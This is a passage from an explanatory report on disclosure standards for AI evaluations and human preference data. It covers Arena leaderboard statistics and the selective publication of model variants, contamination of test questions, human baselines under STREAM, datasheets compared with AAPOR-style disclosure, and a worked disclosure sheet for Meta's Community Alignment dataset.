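| Human review | People saw the model's choice in 5,000 pairs and changed 6% |
| Checked subset | 500 pairs, picked at random; people judged them without seeing the model's choice |
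| Label on each record | "Human", "AI", "human after seeing AI" or "unknown" |

The human review entry should include the share of labels that people changed. A low share, such as 6%, could mean that the model labelled well or that the reviewers accepted its labels too readily, and the checked subset helps to show which. The producer should publish both the model's and the human judgements on that subset, because an agreement score alone doesn't show the direction of the model's errors, which is needed to correct for them.

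The labels on individual records are probably the most useful item, because anyone could remove the AI judgements and check whether the result still held. "Human" would mean only that the producer had assigned the task to a person, since the producer can't rule out hidden AI use. The producer could also report what it told raters about AI use, how it checked for undisclosed use and how many judgements it removed.

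Publishing prompts that contain profiles of real people can compromise those people's privacy. In one of the surveys that Wang, Shan and Ku used, four demographic facts were enough to single out 0.1% of respondents, and adding eight earlier answers raised this to 90%. For such prompts, the producer should publish the wording without the personal details.

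## Choosing prompts, models and results for a published evaluation

A producer that fully describes its raters and AI judges can still mislead readers through its choice of what to test and publish. A pollster would mislead readers in the same way by running ten polls and releasing only the most flattering one. Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by users' votes, are useful for studying these choices because outside researchers have examined the best-known one, Arena, in detail.

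### How votes become a score

On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then picks one, calls a tie or says that both are bad. Simply counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, but with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. On its scale, which comes from chess ratings, the formula is:

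P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 10 points above wins 51.4%. Suppose model X wins 64% of its votes against an opponent rated 1,200, while model Y wins 55% against an opponent rated 1,300. X is then rated 1,300 and Y about 1,335, so Y ranks higher despite winning less often.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list the assumptions behind these predictions: the votes must be an unbiased sample, a chain of match-ups must connect all the models, and if model A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) warns that the predicted odds can be wrong for related versions of a model.

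Leading models often have similar scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 rating points. A developer that advertises only its model's rank leaves out the "rank spread" that Arena now publishes beside it. For example, if three models have confidence intervals entirely above a model's own and eight others have intervals that overlap it, that model could be anywhere from 4th to 12th.

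Developers should also say which ranking they are quoting. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a version of its ranking that adjusts for answer length and for headings, bold text and lists. Some users value a well-laid-out answer, so neither version is simply the right one, but a developer could quote whichever ranks its model higher.

### Which prompts count, and when people voted

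Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. If coding makes up 20% of the prompts, the model wins 50% overall. If coding makes up 40%, the same model wins 55%.

Arena's prompts shifted in this direction in May 2026, when it began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chats it had been turning into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new prompts tended to be longer and harder, with more coding. The new votes also favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. Arena corrected for both biases and published a dated explanation, which is good disclosure.

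Other changelog entries are less informative. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason in the entry. A producer that drops votes or prompts should publish the reason, the number dropped and the results with and without them, as it would for excluded raters.

The date when votes are collected matters even if the prompts stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher, so new voters can't be the whole explanation. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the decisive votes.

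Because voters' standards can change, a ranking may hold up better over time than a claim that users found 80% of answers acceptable. Producers that report such a percentage could keep some unchanged models in the test as a reference. Chen and colleagues used other models' results to estimate the change in voters' standards, which cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### The best of ten equal models

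Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model on a leaderboard. Each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The developer then releases the top-scoring variant and publishes only its score.

The ten errors average about zero, but if they follow a bell curve, the largest is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The published score will therefore be about 15 points too high on average, even though every vote was genuine.

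| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The usual confidence interval assumes that the developer chose the model before seeing the scores, so it doesn't correct for choosing one afterward. A model with a 15-point lead wins only 52% of the time, which users would hardly notice, but that lead can move it up several places in a crowded ranking.

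Fresh votes solve the problem if the leaderboard counts only those. If it adds 2,000 new votes to the original 1,200, an excess of about 6 points remains. If the variants really differ, the top scorer is probably better than average as well as lucky. Readers can't judge how much is luck unless they know how many variants the developer tried and how the others scored.

### Private testing on Arena

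Singh and colleagues found that some developers had tested many model variants on Arena under anonymous names and could keep the results private. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer could gain by submitting several variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

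Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated advantage of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If 50 variants were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 6 points and the top score would be about 14 points too high, which is closer to Arena's figure. An advantage of 50 or 100 points would require variants that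 differed in quality, so part of it would reflect a real difference.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But Singh and colleagues say they learned only after contacting Arena about another matter in November 2024 that some developers were testing several variants. They found no private models from academic labs.

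Developers also receive data from Arena, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena disputed a related figure, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models for which only the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are released brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

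Publishing every score would not remove the advantage of submitting more models. Hays and colleagues show that a developer can improve its best rank by openly submitting near-copies, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes put some of those models in a different order, those models all get the lowest of their scores. For example, suppose a developer ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1,290 and B scores 1,310 by luck, both receive 1,290, so the developer gains nothing by adding B. The method did well in simulations based on Arena data, but those simulations assumed that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

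### Arena's rules in 2026

The table compares five recommendations by Singh and colleagues with two versions of Arena's rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the rules as of 30 April, and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is similar, with some changes.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results with the developer, which may withdraw a model during testing |
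| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system; the rules give no number |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Choose match-ups that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

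If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it also marks the model's score as "preliminary" until the model has collected "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the older votes still count afterwards.

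Arena said that Meta should have been clearer that the version of Llama 4 it submitted was customised to appeal to voters (Willison, 2025). A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's full release must now also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Even with these rules, readers can't tell how many variants a developer tried. The developer could disclose the number in one sentence, such as "We tested 12 variants on Arena in March, and the other 11 scored between 1,240 and 1,275."

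AAPOR's rules on sponsors and funders would suit leaderboards too. LMArena, as Arena was then called, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $150 million from investors including Felicis, UC Investments and Andreessen Horowitz. Its changelog mentions "our customers". A leaderboard's operator should disclose whether any developer it ranks is a customer or shares an investor with it. The operator should also separate rankings based on votes from those produced by AI judges, since Arena began using reward models as well as votes to rank models in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*.

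### Human baselines as small surveys

Some evaluations compare a model's score with the scores of people who took the same test. This *human baseline* is a small survey, and readers need many of the same facts about it as about other surveys. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Citing Wei and others (2025), they note that developers have described a model as "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans were. Wei and others also recommend standards for baselines. STREAM calls for reporting the sample, how it was recruited, the conditions people worked under, their scores, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

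Two human baselines show why the test conditions matter. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a cognitive test for language models, gave 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers up to about five hours each. They could use calculators and dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots, and earned $70 if their work passed the quality checks. The fact checkers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could use AI tools and answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes. For a model, beating people who have hours to work without search or chatbots is quite a different achievement from beating people who can use AI tools but spend about three minutes per question.

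Groups of 12 also give imprecise averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on a group's average is about 7.6 points, so a model that scores 5 points above that average may not be better than the people the group is meant to represent. With the 420 fact checkers who remained after four failed attention checks, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

Even a well-run baseline can mislead if the model took an easier test. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added published expert scores to the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose report had none. The model outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while the model had to pick only one.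 Reed and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who saw only the bars on a chart would probably assume that the experts and the model took the same test.

### Test questions in the training data

A model may score well because it has already seen the questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions and 100 of them were in the training data. If the model answers 95% of those 100 correctly and 60% of the other 400, its overall score is 67%. The 60% is probably a better estimate of how it would do on new questions, although the two sets might also differ in difficulty.

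Usually only the developer can do this calculation, because outsiders can't search the training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. A useful disclosure would give the share of questions found in the training data, the score with and without them, and the search method. A search for exact copies, for example, would miss reworded or translated questions.

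Preference evaluations are less vulnerable to memorised questions because users keep writing new prompts, but a developer can still train on prompts and votes from the same site. Singh and colleagues tested this with Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts drawn from Arena. As they raised Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge decided those wins, so the experiment doesn't show how much its win rate would rise with human voters. Readers still have reason to ask whether a developer trained on data from the leaderboard it is quoting.

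### What reporting guidance asks for

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies, before settling on STREAM's 28 criteria. Like AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The information must be in the developer's own report, so a reader doesn't have to look up the original paper to learn how the human baseline worked.

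Several criteria directly address selection. A developer must state the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, explain how it chose that part. It must also identify the model versions it tested, state how many times it ran each test, and disclose any changes to the test's recommended method.

That last criterion can affect a report's conclusions. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's designers later ran the harder version, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown.

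Reed and colleagues checked reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from spring 2025 against STREAM and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven, such as giving an example question, were met by none. The reports came out before STREAM existed, and all three researchers had helped write it, so the results are better read as a list of gaps than as a grade.

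STREAM's criteria don't cover how many other evaluations or variants the developer tried and left out, or whether test items overlap with training data (contamination). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for contamination checks and for details on where test items came from and how representative they are, but its reporting items are broader than STREAM's criteria and harder to mark as met or unmet.

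More basic facts are often missing from research papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined human evaluations of long AI-written texts at language-technology conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found that 15% of papers didn't report the sample size and 23% didn't report the number of raters. No paper used a standard calculation to set its sample size in advance.

### Secret questions

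Publishing test questions lets other people repeat an evaluation, but developers may then train models on those questions, deliberately or by accident. In evaluations about weapons, the questions themselves may be dangerous.

Publishing a single question can show readers what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One example would have shown them which, while keeping the other 32 questions secret. Under STREAM, developers can black out sensitive parts of an example and should state whether it is typical of the test.

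LMArena has released the code behind its rankings, and anyone can run it on the votes that the company publishes. But the company releases only a fraction of its data, so its claim that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" is too strong. An outsider could find a mistake in the formula this way but couldn't count the private variants.

Test producers could also keep the questions secret while the test is in use and release them when they retire it. If they published a digital fingerprint of the question file at the start, readers could later confirm that nobody had changed the questions.

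For questions too dangerous ever to publish, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, that has seen the withheld details. The statement is more useful if it specifies what the body checked, as in "We read all 33 questions and reran the test on the released model," rather than just "We reviewed the evaluation." Readers then know which facts they are taking on trust.

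## Datasheets and survey-style disclosure compared on one dataset

AI researchers already have their own forms for describing a dataset, so a producer might reasonably ask why it should also fill in one designed for pollsters. The best known is the *datasheet*, a document that answers a fixed list of questions about a dataset's origin, contents and uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard equivalent, and developers could easily use a dataset for something it didn't suit.

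### What a datasheet covers

The January 2020 version has just over 50 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | What the producer describes |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it |
| Composition | What each record contains, how many there are, known errors, and any sensitive or identifying information |
| Collection process | How and when the data came in, how any sample was drawn, who did the work and for what pay, and whether people consented |
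| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the producer changed, and whether it kept the raw data |
| Uses | What people have done with the dataset, and what they shouldn't do with it |
| Distribution | Who can have it, under what licence and with what legal restrictions |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how corrections and new versions will reach users |

*A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reproduces the list with slightly different wording and keeps the questions on funding and pay.

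The questions are meant to help the people who make a dataset as well as those who use it. Gebru and colleagues want producers to read all of them before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. They oppose automating the process for the same reason. A team that first thinks about consent when it publishes can't easily go back and ask for it.

Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions after trials with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. After lawyers commented, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked factual questions instead. Factual questions would also suit a disclosure standard for raters, because "How many raters did you remove, and why?" is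 easier to answer honestly than "Was your quality control adequate?"

Datasheets are voluntary, and producers can adapt the questions or leave out those that don't apply. They aren't meant to prove what a dataset contains, and no one reviews them the way AAPOR reviews Transparency Initiative members' reports.

A datasheet's main weakness for preference data is that it treats labelling as a kind of processing. One question covers who collected the data and what they earned. The group that includes labelling has only three questions: what the producer did, whether it kept the raw data, and whether its software is available. Those three may be enough when the labels identify photographs that contain a bicycle, but not when the labels are people's opinions.

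Datasheets also let producers skip several questions, including those on consent, if the dataset doesn't "relate to people". A preference dataset relates to its raters, but a producer who thought of it as a collection of chatbot conversations might skip those questions.

### What other formats add

Several later formats fill some of these gaps. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed *data statements* for language datasets and, as Gebru and colleagues note, suggested recording the native language and socioeconomic status of the people who label the data. Google instead shortened the datasheet into a *data card*, which it released with the Open Images collection. Busy teams are more likely to complete a short form, but users get less information from it.

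*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) comes closest to what preference data needs. Its 25 questions are all about labelling by crowd workers. Producers give the exact instructions, explain how they tested the wording, name the platform and state the pay. They also say how they chose the raters, whether they analysed disagreements, how they turned individual answers into the published labels, and whether raters can later withdraw their data.

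Its worked example is an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. The producer chose raters who had experienced online harassment and explains why, which makes the example a good illustration of a deliberately unrepresentative sample. But in the answer about instructions, the producer also mentions removing responses "below a minimum duration" without giving the limit, and assumes that any remaining careless answers are random. Open questions make this kind of answer easy to give. A request for the time limit and the number of responses removed would have been harder to sidestep.

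Shimorina and Belz designed *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) to describe a single experiment in which people judge the outputs of comparable systems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions, which cover topics such as the statistical power of the sample, what the evaluators see, and how much they can choose when and how fast they work. Researchers can answer most of these questions before the study starts. If they published those answers in advance, readers could tell whether the researchers had changed the sample size or the quality checks after seeing the results.

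Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, stores dataset descriptions in labelled fields that software can read. An extension adds fields for the annotation platform and the annotators' demographics. If dataset producers filled these in consistently, anyone could search thousands of datasets for those with the platform field blank.

### The forms compared item by item

In the table, "direct" means a question or rule names the topic. "Loose" means a careful producer would probably mention the topic, but a producer could answer every question without mentioning it. The AAPOR column covers only AAPOR's disclosure items, including those that must be disclosed on request, not its separate rules on how to treat participants.

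| Topic | AAPOR | Datasheets | *CrowdWorkSheets* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment of raters | Direct | Loose | Direct |
| Refusals and dropout | Direct | Absent | Absent |
| Pay | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Verification of raters | Direct | Loose | Loose |
| Exclusions | Direct | Loose | Loose |
| Workload per rater | Absent | Loose | Absent |
| Vendors | Direct | Loose | Direct |
| Synthetic content | Direct | Loose | Absent |
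| Instructions and screens | Direct | Loose | Direct |
| Weighting | Direct | Absent | Absent |
| Precision | Direct | Loose | Loose |
| Consent and withdrawal | Absent | Direct | Direct |
| Licence and permitted uses | Absent | Direct | Loose |
| Updates and corrections | Absent | Direct | Direct |

Some of these marks are debatable. *CrowdWorkSheets* gets a "direct" for vendors because it requires producers to name the platform, although it has no question about subcontractors. Datasheets get a "loose" for synthetic content because one question gives model-based guesses of someone's age or language as an example of derived data. In 2018, few people were thinking about using AI models in place of raters.

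Instructions are marked "loose" because producers filling in a datasheet can truthfully describe the "mechanisms or procedures" they used to collect the data and still omit details that can change the result. For example, "Contractors compared pairs of answers in a web browser" leaves out how a good answer was defined, how the screen was laid out and what order the answers appeared in.

Datasheets cover raters' workload slightly better than AAPOR does. One datasheet question is whether the data shows how records relate to one another, such as users' film ratings. A producer that answered it properly would say whether each judgement carries a code for its rater. If it does, anyone can count how many judgements each rater made.

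The bottom three rows are a strength of datasheets. A company that wants to train a product on a preference dataset needs a licence, unlike someone reading a poll in a newspaper. The company also needs to know if the producer finds 5,000 corrupted records a year later.

### Describing a dataset and supporting a claim

The forms differ because they serve different purposes. A datasheet describes a dataset that people will reuse, often for purposes its makers didn't foresee, while a survey disclosure supports a particular claim at the time of publication. Readers of a poll need to know its sample size, for example, but they don't need a maintenance plan.

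Meta's *Community Alignment* grew from "almost 200,000 comparisons" when Zhang and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2025 to 233,319 when they published it at a conference in 2026. A datasheet should change with its dataset, but a result from 2025 still rests on the smaller version. AAPOR's journal form, *Template for the AAPOR Appendix A* (2026), avoids this problem because the publisher prints the completed form with the article. Authors may replace a description with a link only if the linked page is specific to the study and permanently archived.

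A claim can also depend on analysis decisions that are unrelated to how the data was produced. In the YouGov survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the dataset, people chose among four answers to each prompt. Three represented different values, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama, Meta's own model. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, and Indians 35%. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer, because the default answers usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values and would have given those values two of the four options.

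Zhang and colleagues disclose this and also show the results with the default answers included. The preferences then shift towards self-expression, but many people in every country still lean the other way, so the paper's main finding still holds. A datasheet for the survey could have described all four options fully without mentioning that the headline chart omitted most of the Americans' choices, so that omission should be disclosed with the chart.

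Producers could therefore publish a datasheet with each dataset and a short survey-style disclosure with each result. They wouldn't need a new form for the datasheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already cover some of what a security reviewer needs and proposes adding a few questions to them. Adding a few questions about raters would work just as well.

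### A disclosure sheet for *Community Alignment*

*Community Alignment* is a good test case because its producer disclosed more than most do. In each conversation, a rater chose the best of four answers, wrote a follow-up message and chose again, for two to four turns. The entries for the survey-style items in the table come from the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Item | What the paper gives | Status |
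|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Meta, whose staff designed the project | Stated |
| Population | People who use generative AI in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Stated |
| Recruitment | A labelling platform hired 3,603 raters to match demographic targets; no description of its pool | Partly stated |
| Refusals and dropout | Invitations often didn't lead to completed work; no numbers | Missing |
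| Pay | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education; no breakdown | Partly stated |
| Dates | 10 April to 5 May and 19 September to 7 October 2025 | Stated |
| Instructions and screens | Full text of the instructions; nothing on whether the order of the answers varied | Partly stated |
| Verification | Native speakers in four countries, some English everywhere; nothing on identity checks | Partly stated |
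| Exclusions | More than 350 raters removed; no count for each rule | Partly stated |
| Workload | Median of 26 conversations, maximum of 249; a code for each rater | Stated |
| Vendor | "The vendor" | Missing |
| Synthetic content | Llama wrote every answer and most of the opening prompts; no count of raters suspected of using AI | Partly stated |
| Weighting | No weights, but a balanced subset for each country; target percentages not printed | Partly stated |
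| Precision | No estimate for any population | Depends on the claim |

The entry on population is better than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues say whom their raters should represent, which many developers never do. They tried to match AI users in each country on age, gender, education and ethnicity, and they admit that they missed this target. Their first wave was so unbalanced that they ran a second to recruit more people from the groups it lacked.

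The *Community Alignment* documentation also reports workload well. The busiest rater completed 249 of the 90,256 conversations, so any 20 raters produced at most 5.5% of the total. In Anthropic's early dataset, about 20 people produced 80%. The average *Community Alignment* rater made about 65 comparisons. If everyone had made the same number and ρ (the similarity between one rater's judgements) were 0.05, the design effect would be about 4.2, and the 233,319 comparisons would be equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones. The released data includes the rater codes, so anyone can replace these assumptions with real figures.

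Synthetic content is also easier to identify from the data than from the prose. A field in each record shows whether the conversation began with a prewritten prompt, and 62,295 (69%) did. Llama drafted those prompts with instructions to avoid subjects such as health and politics, and professionals translated them. The rest began with prompts that raters wrote themselves, which could be about anything important to them, including politics. A developer interested in how people talk to chatbots can keep only the conversations with rater-written prompts.

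### What the quality checks could catch

Quality control takes up more than a page of the paper, and the detail is valuable because it lets a reader test the rules. Every rater began with ten training tasks. Of these, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was related to the prompt. The project removed anyone who failed two or more.

That is slightly less than one test per rater. If software handed out the tests at random, only about a quarter of raters would have seen two, and the rule would have caught only about 15% of people who clicked at random. The vendor may have distributed the tests differently. Each group of 500 raters also had to pass 85% of its tests before moving on, and auditors read a sample of the raters' written reasons for their choices. Even so, "we removed anyone who failed two attention tests" sounds much stricter than the rule probably was.

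It is unclear from the paper whether the 3,603 people include the 350 or more who were removed for failing the checks. If they do, some of the removed people's judgements may still be in the data. If they don't, the project lost about 9% of everyone who started.

Written reasons accompany 44% of the comparisons in the dataset, but the project asked for them in only 28% of judgements during the main phase. Raters had to explain every choice during training, so the released data might include tasks they did while still learning. Meta could clear this up by stating whether training tasks were included.

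### Gaps that would change how people use the data

Many of the missing items hardly matter for Meta's intended use. A developer who wants a model to learn an individual's tastes needs long records from each person, but has little need for those people to resemble the population of Italy. The 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged are also useful for studying disagreement, whoever those people were.

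The order of the answers could matter even there. In the first turn, Llama wrote three answers designed to reflect different values, and the project added the model's ordinary answer as the fourth. If the ordinary answer always came last on the screen, nobody could tell from the first turn alone whether raters were responding to its content or its position. In later turns, Llama wrote all four answers together, so someone using the dataset could check how often raters chose the last one and correct for position. The correction would be rough because a model asked for four different answers may write a weaker fourth. If the order was random, Meta could remove the doubt by saying so.

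Claims about a country's population are much riskier. All the raters needed some English to read the instructions and write their reasons, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not reflect people who speak none. They also found that raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. That age group made up only 4% of the Indian raters and 12% of the American ones. Without the number of older people who gave up, readers can't tell whether those who stayed were typical of their age or unusually patient with the software.

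The balanced subsets help with some of this. They contain 2,215 raters, chosen to come close to each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity. But balancing on those traits doesn't correct for politics or education. In the full American sample, 33% of raters described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. The balanced American subset is slightly more lopsided, at 34% and 15%. In both, about 41% of raters had at least started a graduate degree.

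Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to treat the balanced subsets as fully representative, yet in their abstract they call the dataset the "most representative" of its kind. Both can be true, since earlier datasets were less representative. But they also say in the abstract that the survey of 15,000 people used representative samples, and a hurried reader could easily assume that the dataset came from those samples. AAPOR's rule that researchers disclose each source separately would help prevent this mistake.

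The strangest omission is the name of the vendor that supplied the dataset's raters, because the paper names the companies behind its other two studies. YouGov recruited people for the survey, and a platform called Remesh ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country. The paper describes the dataset's vendor only as a "data labeling platform". The vendor's ownership is a fair question, because Meta bought its stake in Scale AI between the two waves of data collection. The paper gives no indication that Scale AI was the vendor, but it doesn't rule that out.

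More disclosure can also make raters easier to identify. Anyone with the released data can link each rater's conversations to their age group, gender, education, politics, ethnicity and country. By the paper's percentages, only two of the 703 Brazilian raters were Indigenous. The instructions told raters to leave out names and addresses but invited them to talk about their religion, family and work. Someone who knew one of the two Indigenous raters might recognise them. Datasheets include direct questions about sensitive information and about whether people can be identified by combining details, but AAPOR's disclosure items include none. Meta could merge the rarest ethnic categories in the public file and give the exact ones only to researchers who agree to protect them.

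## What is disclosed in practice and what could change it

Few producers describe their raters as fully as Meta did for *Community Alignment*. The broadest evidence on ordinary practice comes from research papers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how language technology papers describe the people who labelled data or judged AI output.

### What research papers report

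The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers published at six leading venues from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained human annotation. Because one paper may use students for one task and crowd workers for another, they counted each task separately, for a total of 2,667 tasks.

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read every paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To test it, at least two people filled in the same form for each of 41 other papers and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately had matched each other (79.2%).

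| Fact reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Raters per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Filtering after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Items per rater | 16.4% | 25.2% | 22.7% |
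| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |

The 90.4% for recruitment reflects a lenient standard. A paper met this item by saying that the raters were crowd workers, the authors themselves or some other group, such as students. It didn't have to name a platform or, as a pollster would, explain how the raters were selected. Similarly, the 86.5% of tasks counted as reporting the raters' expertise include about 1,060 that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Without those, the rate is about 78%.

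The low figures are also more reliable than the high one. On the test papers, the model's answers matched the settled answer about 88% of the time for training and 84% for language proficiency, but only 59% for recruitment. The search terms probably favoured papers that emphasise their human annotation, so reporting across the whole field may be worse. However, some researchers may have trained their raters without reporting it.

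### Whether a checklist helped

In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, introduced a checklist that prompts authors to consider their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting was already improving by then, so the checklist may not explain why the share of tasks with reusable guidelines almost doubled between the periods in the table. Suppose a reporting score rose by 3 points a year, from 30% in 2018 to 39% in 2021, and then stayed at 40% for four years. The average for the later period would be 5.5 points higher than for the earlier one, even though progress had almost stopped.

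Kunilovskaya and colleagues allowed for this with a method called an interrupted time series. They scored each task by the share of applicable facts that its paper reported, then fitted this formula:

score = a + b × t + c × after + d × t × after

Here *t* is the year minus 2022, and *after* is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. *b* is the old trend, *c* is any sudden jump in 2022, and *d* is the change in the trend. A checklist that improved reporting should produce a jump, a faster rise or both. The researchers found a small jump in 2022, followed by a slower rise than before, and concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

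The checklist may still have improved reporting. It was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. The conferences also adopted the checklist at different times and were changing how they reviewed papers. A straight-line forecast is demanding because authors probably make the easy improvements first, and without the checklist, reporting might have levelled off sooner or even declined. A comparison with similar conferences that never adopted a checklist would be better evidence.

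The slowdown might also reflect a change in the kind of work published. Tasks in which people evaluated a model's output rose from 380 in the first four years to 1,043 in the next four, and papers describe these less fully than tasks that create a dataset. But reporting levelled off for both kinds at about the same time, so this change can't fully explain the slowdown.

Throughout the period, papers that evaluated models left out recruitment, pay, training and quality checks more often than papers on datasets did. The researchers suspect that some of the unnamed raters were the papers' own authors, which would matter a great deal if they were choosing between their own system's answers and a competitor's. Papers on datasets may describe their raters more fully because people who release a dataset expect others to inspect it.

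### What AI companies disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no items, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score in the latest edition listed, from December 2025, was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

Much of that fall may reflect changes in the index itself. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the items, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about 5 or 6 points, and even that comparison mixes old items with new ones. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers wrote the first draft of the report for six companies that didn't submit one, and those companies scored about half as much on average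 as the others.

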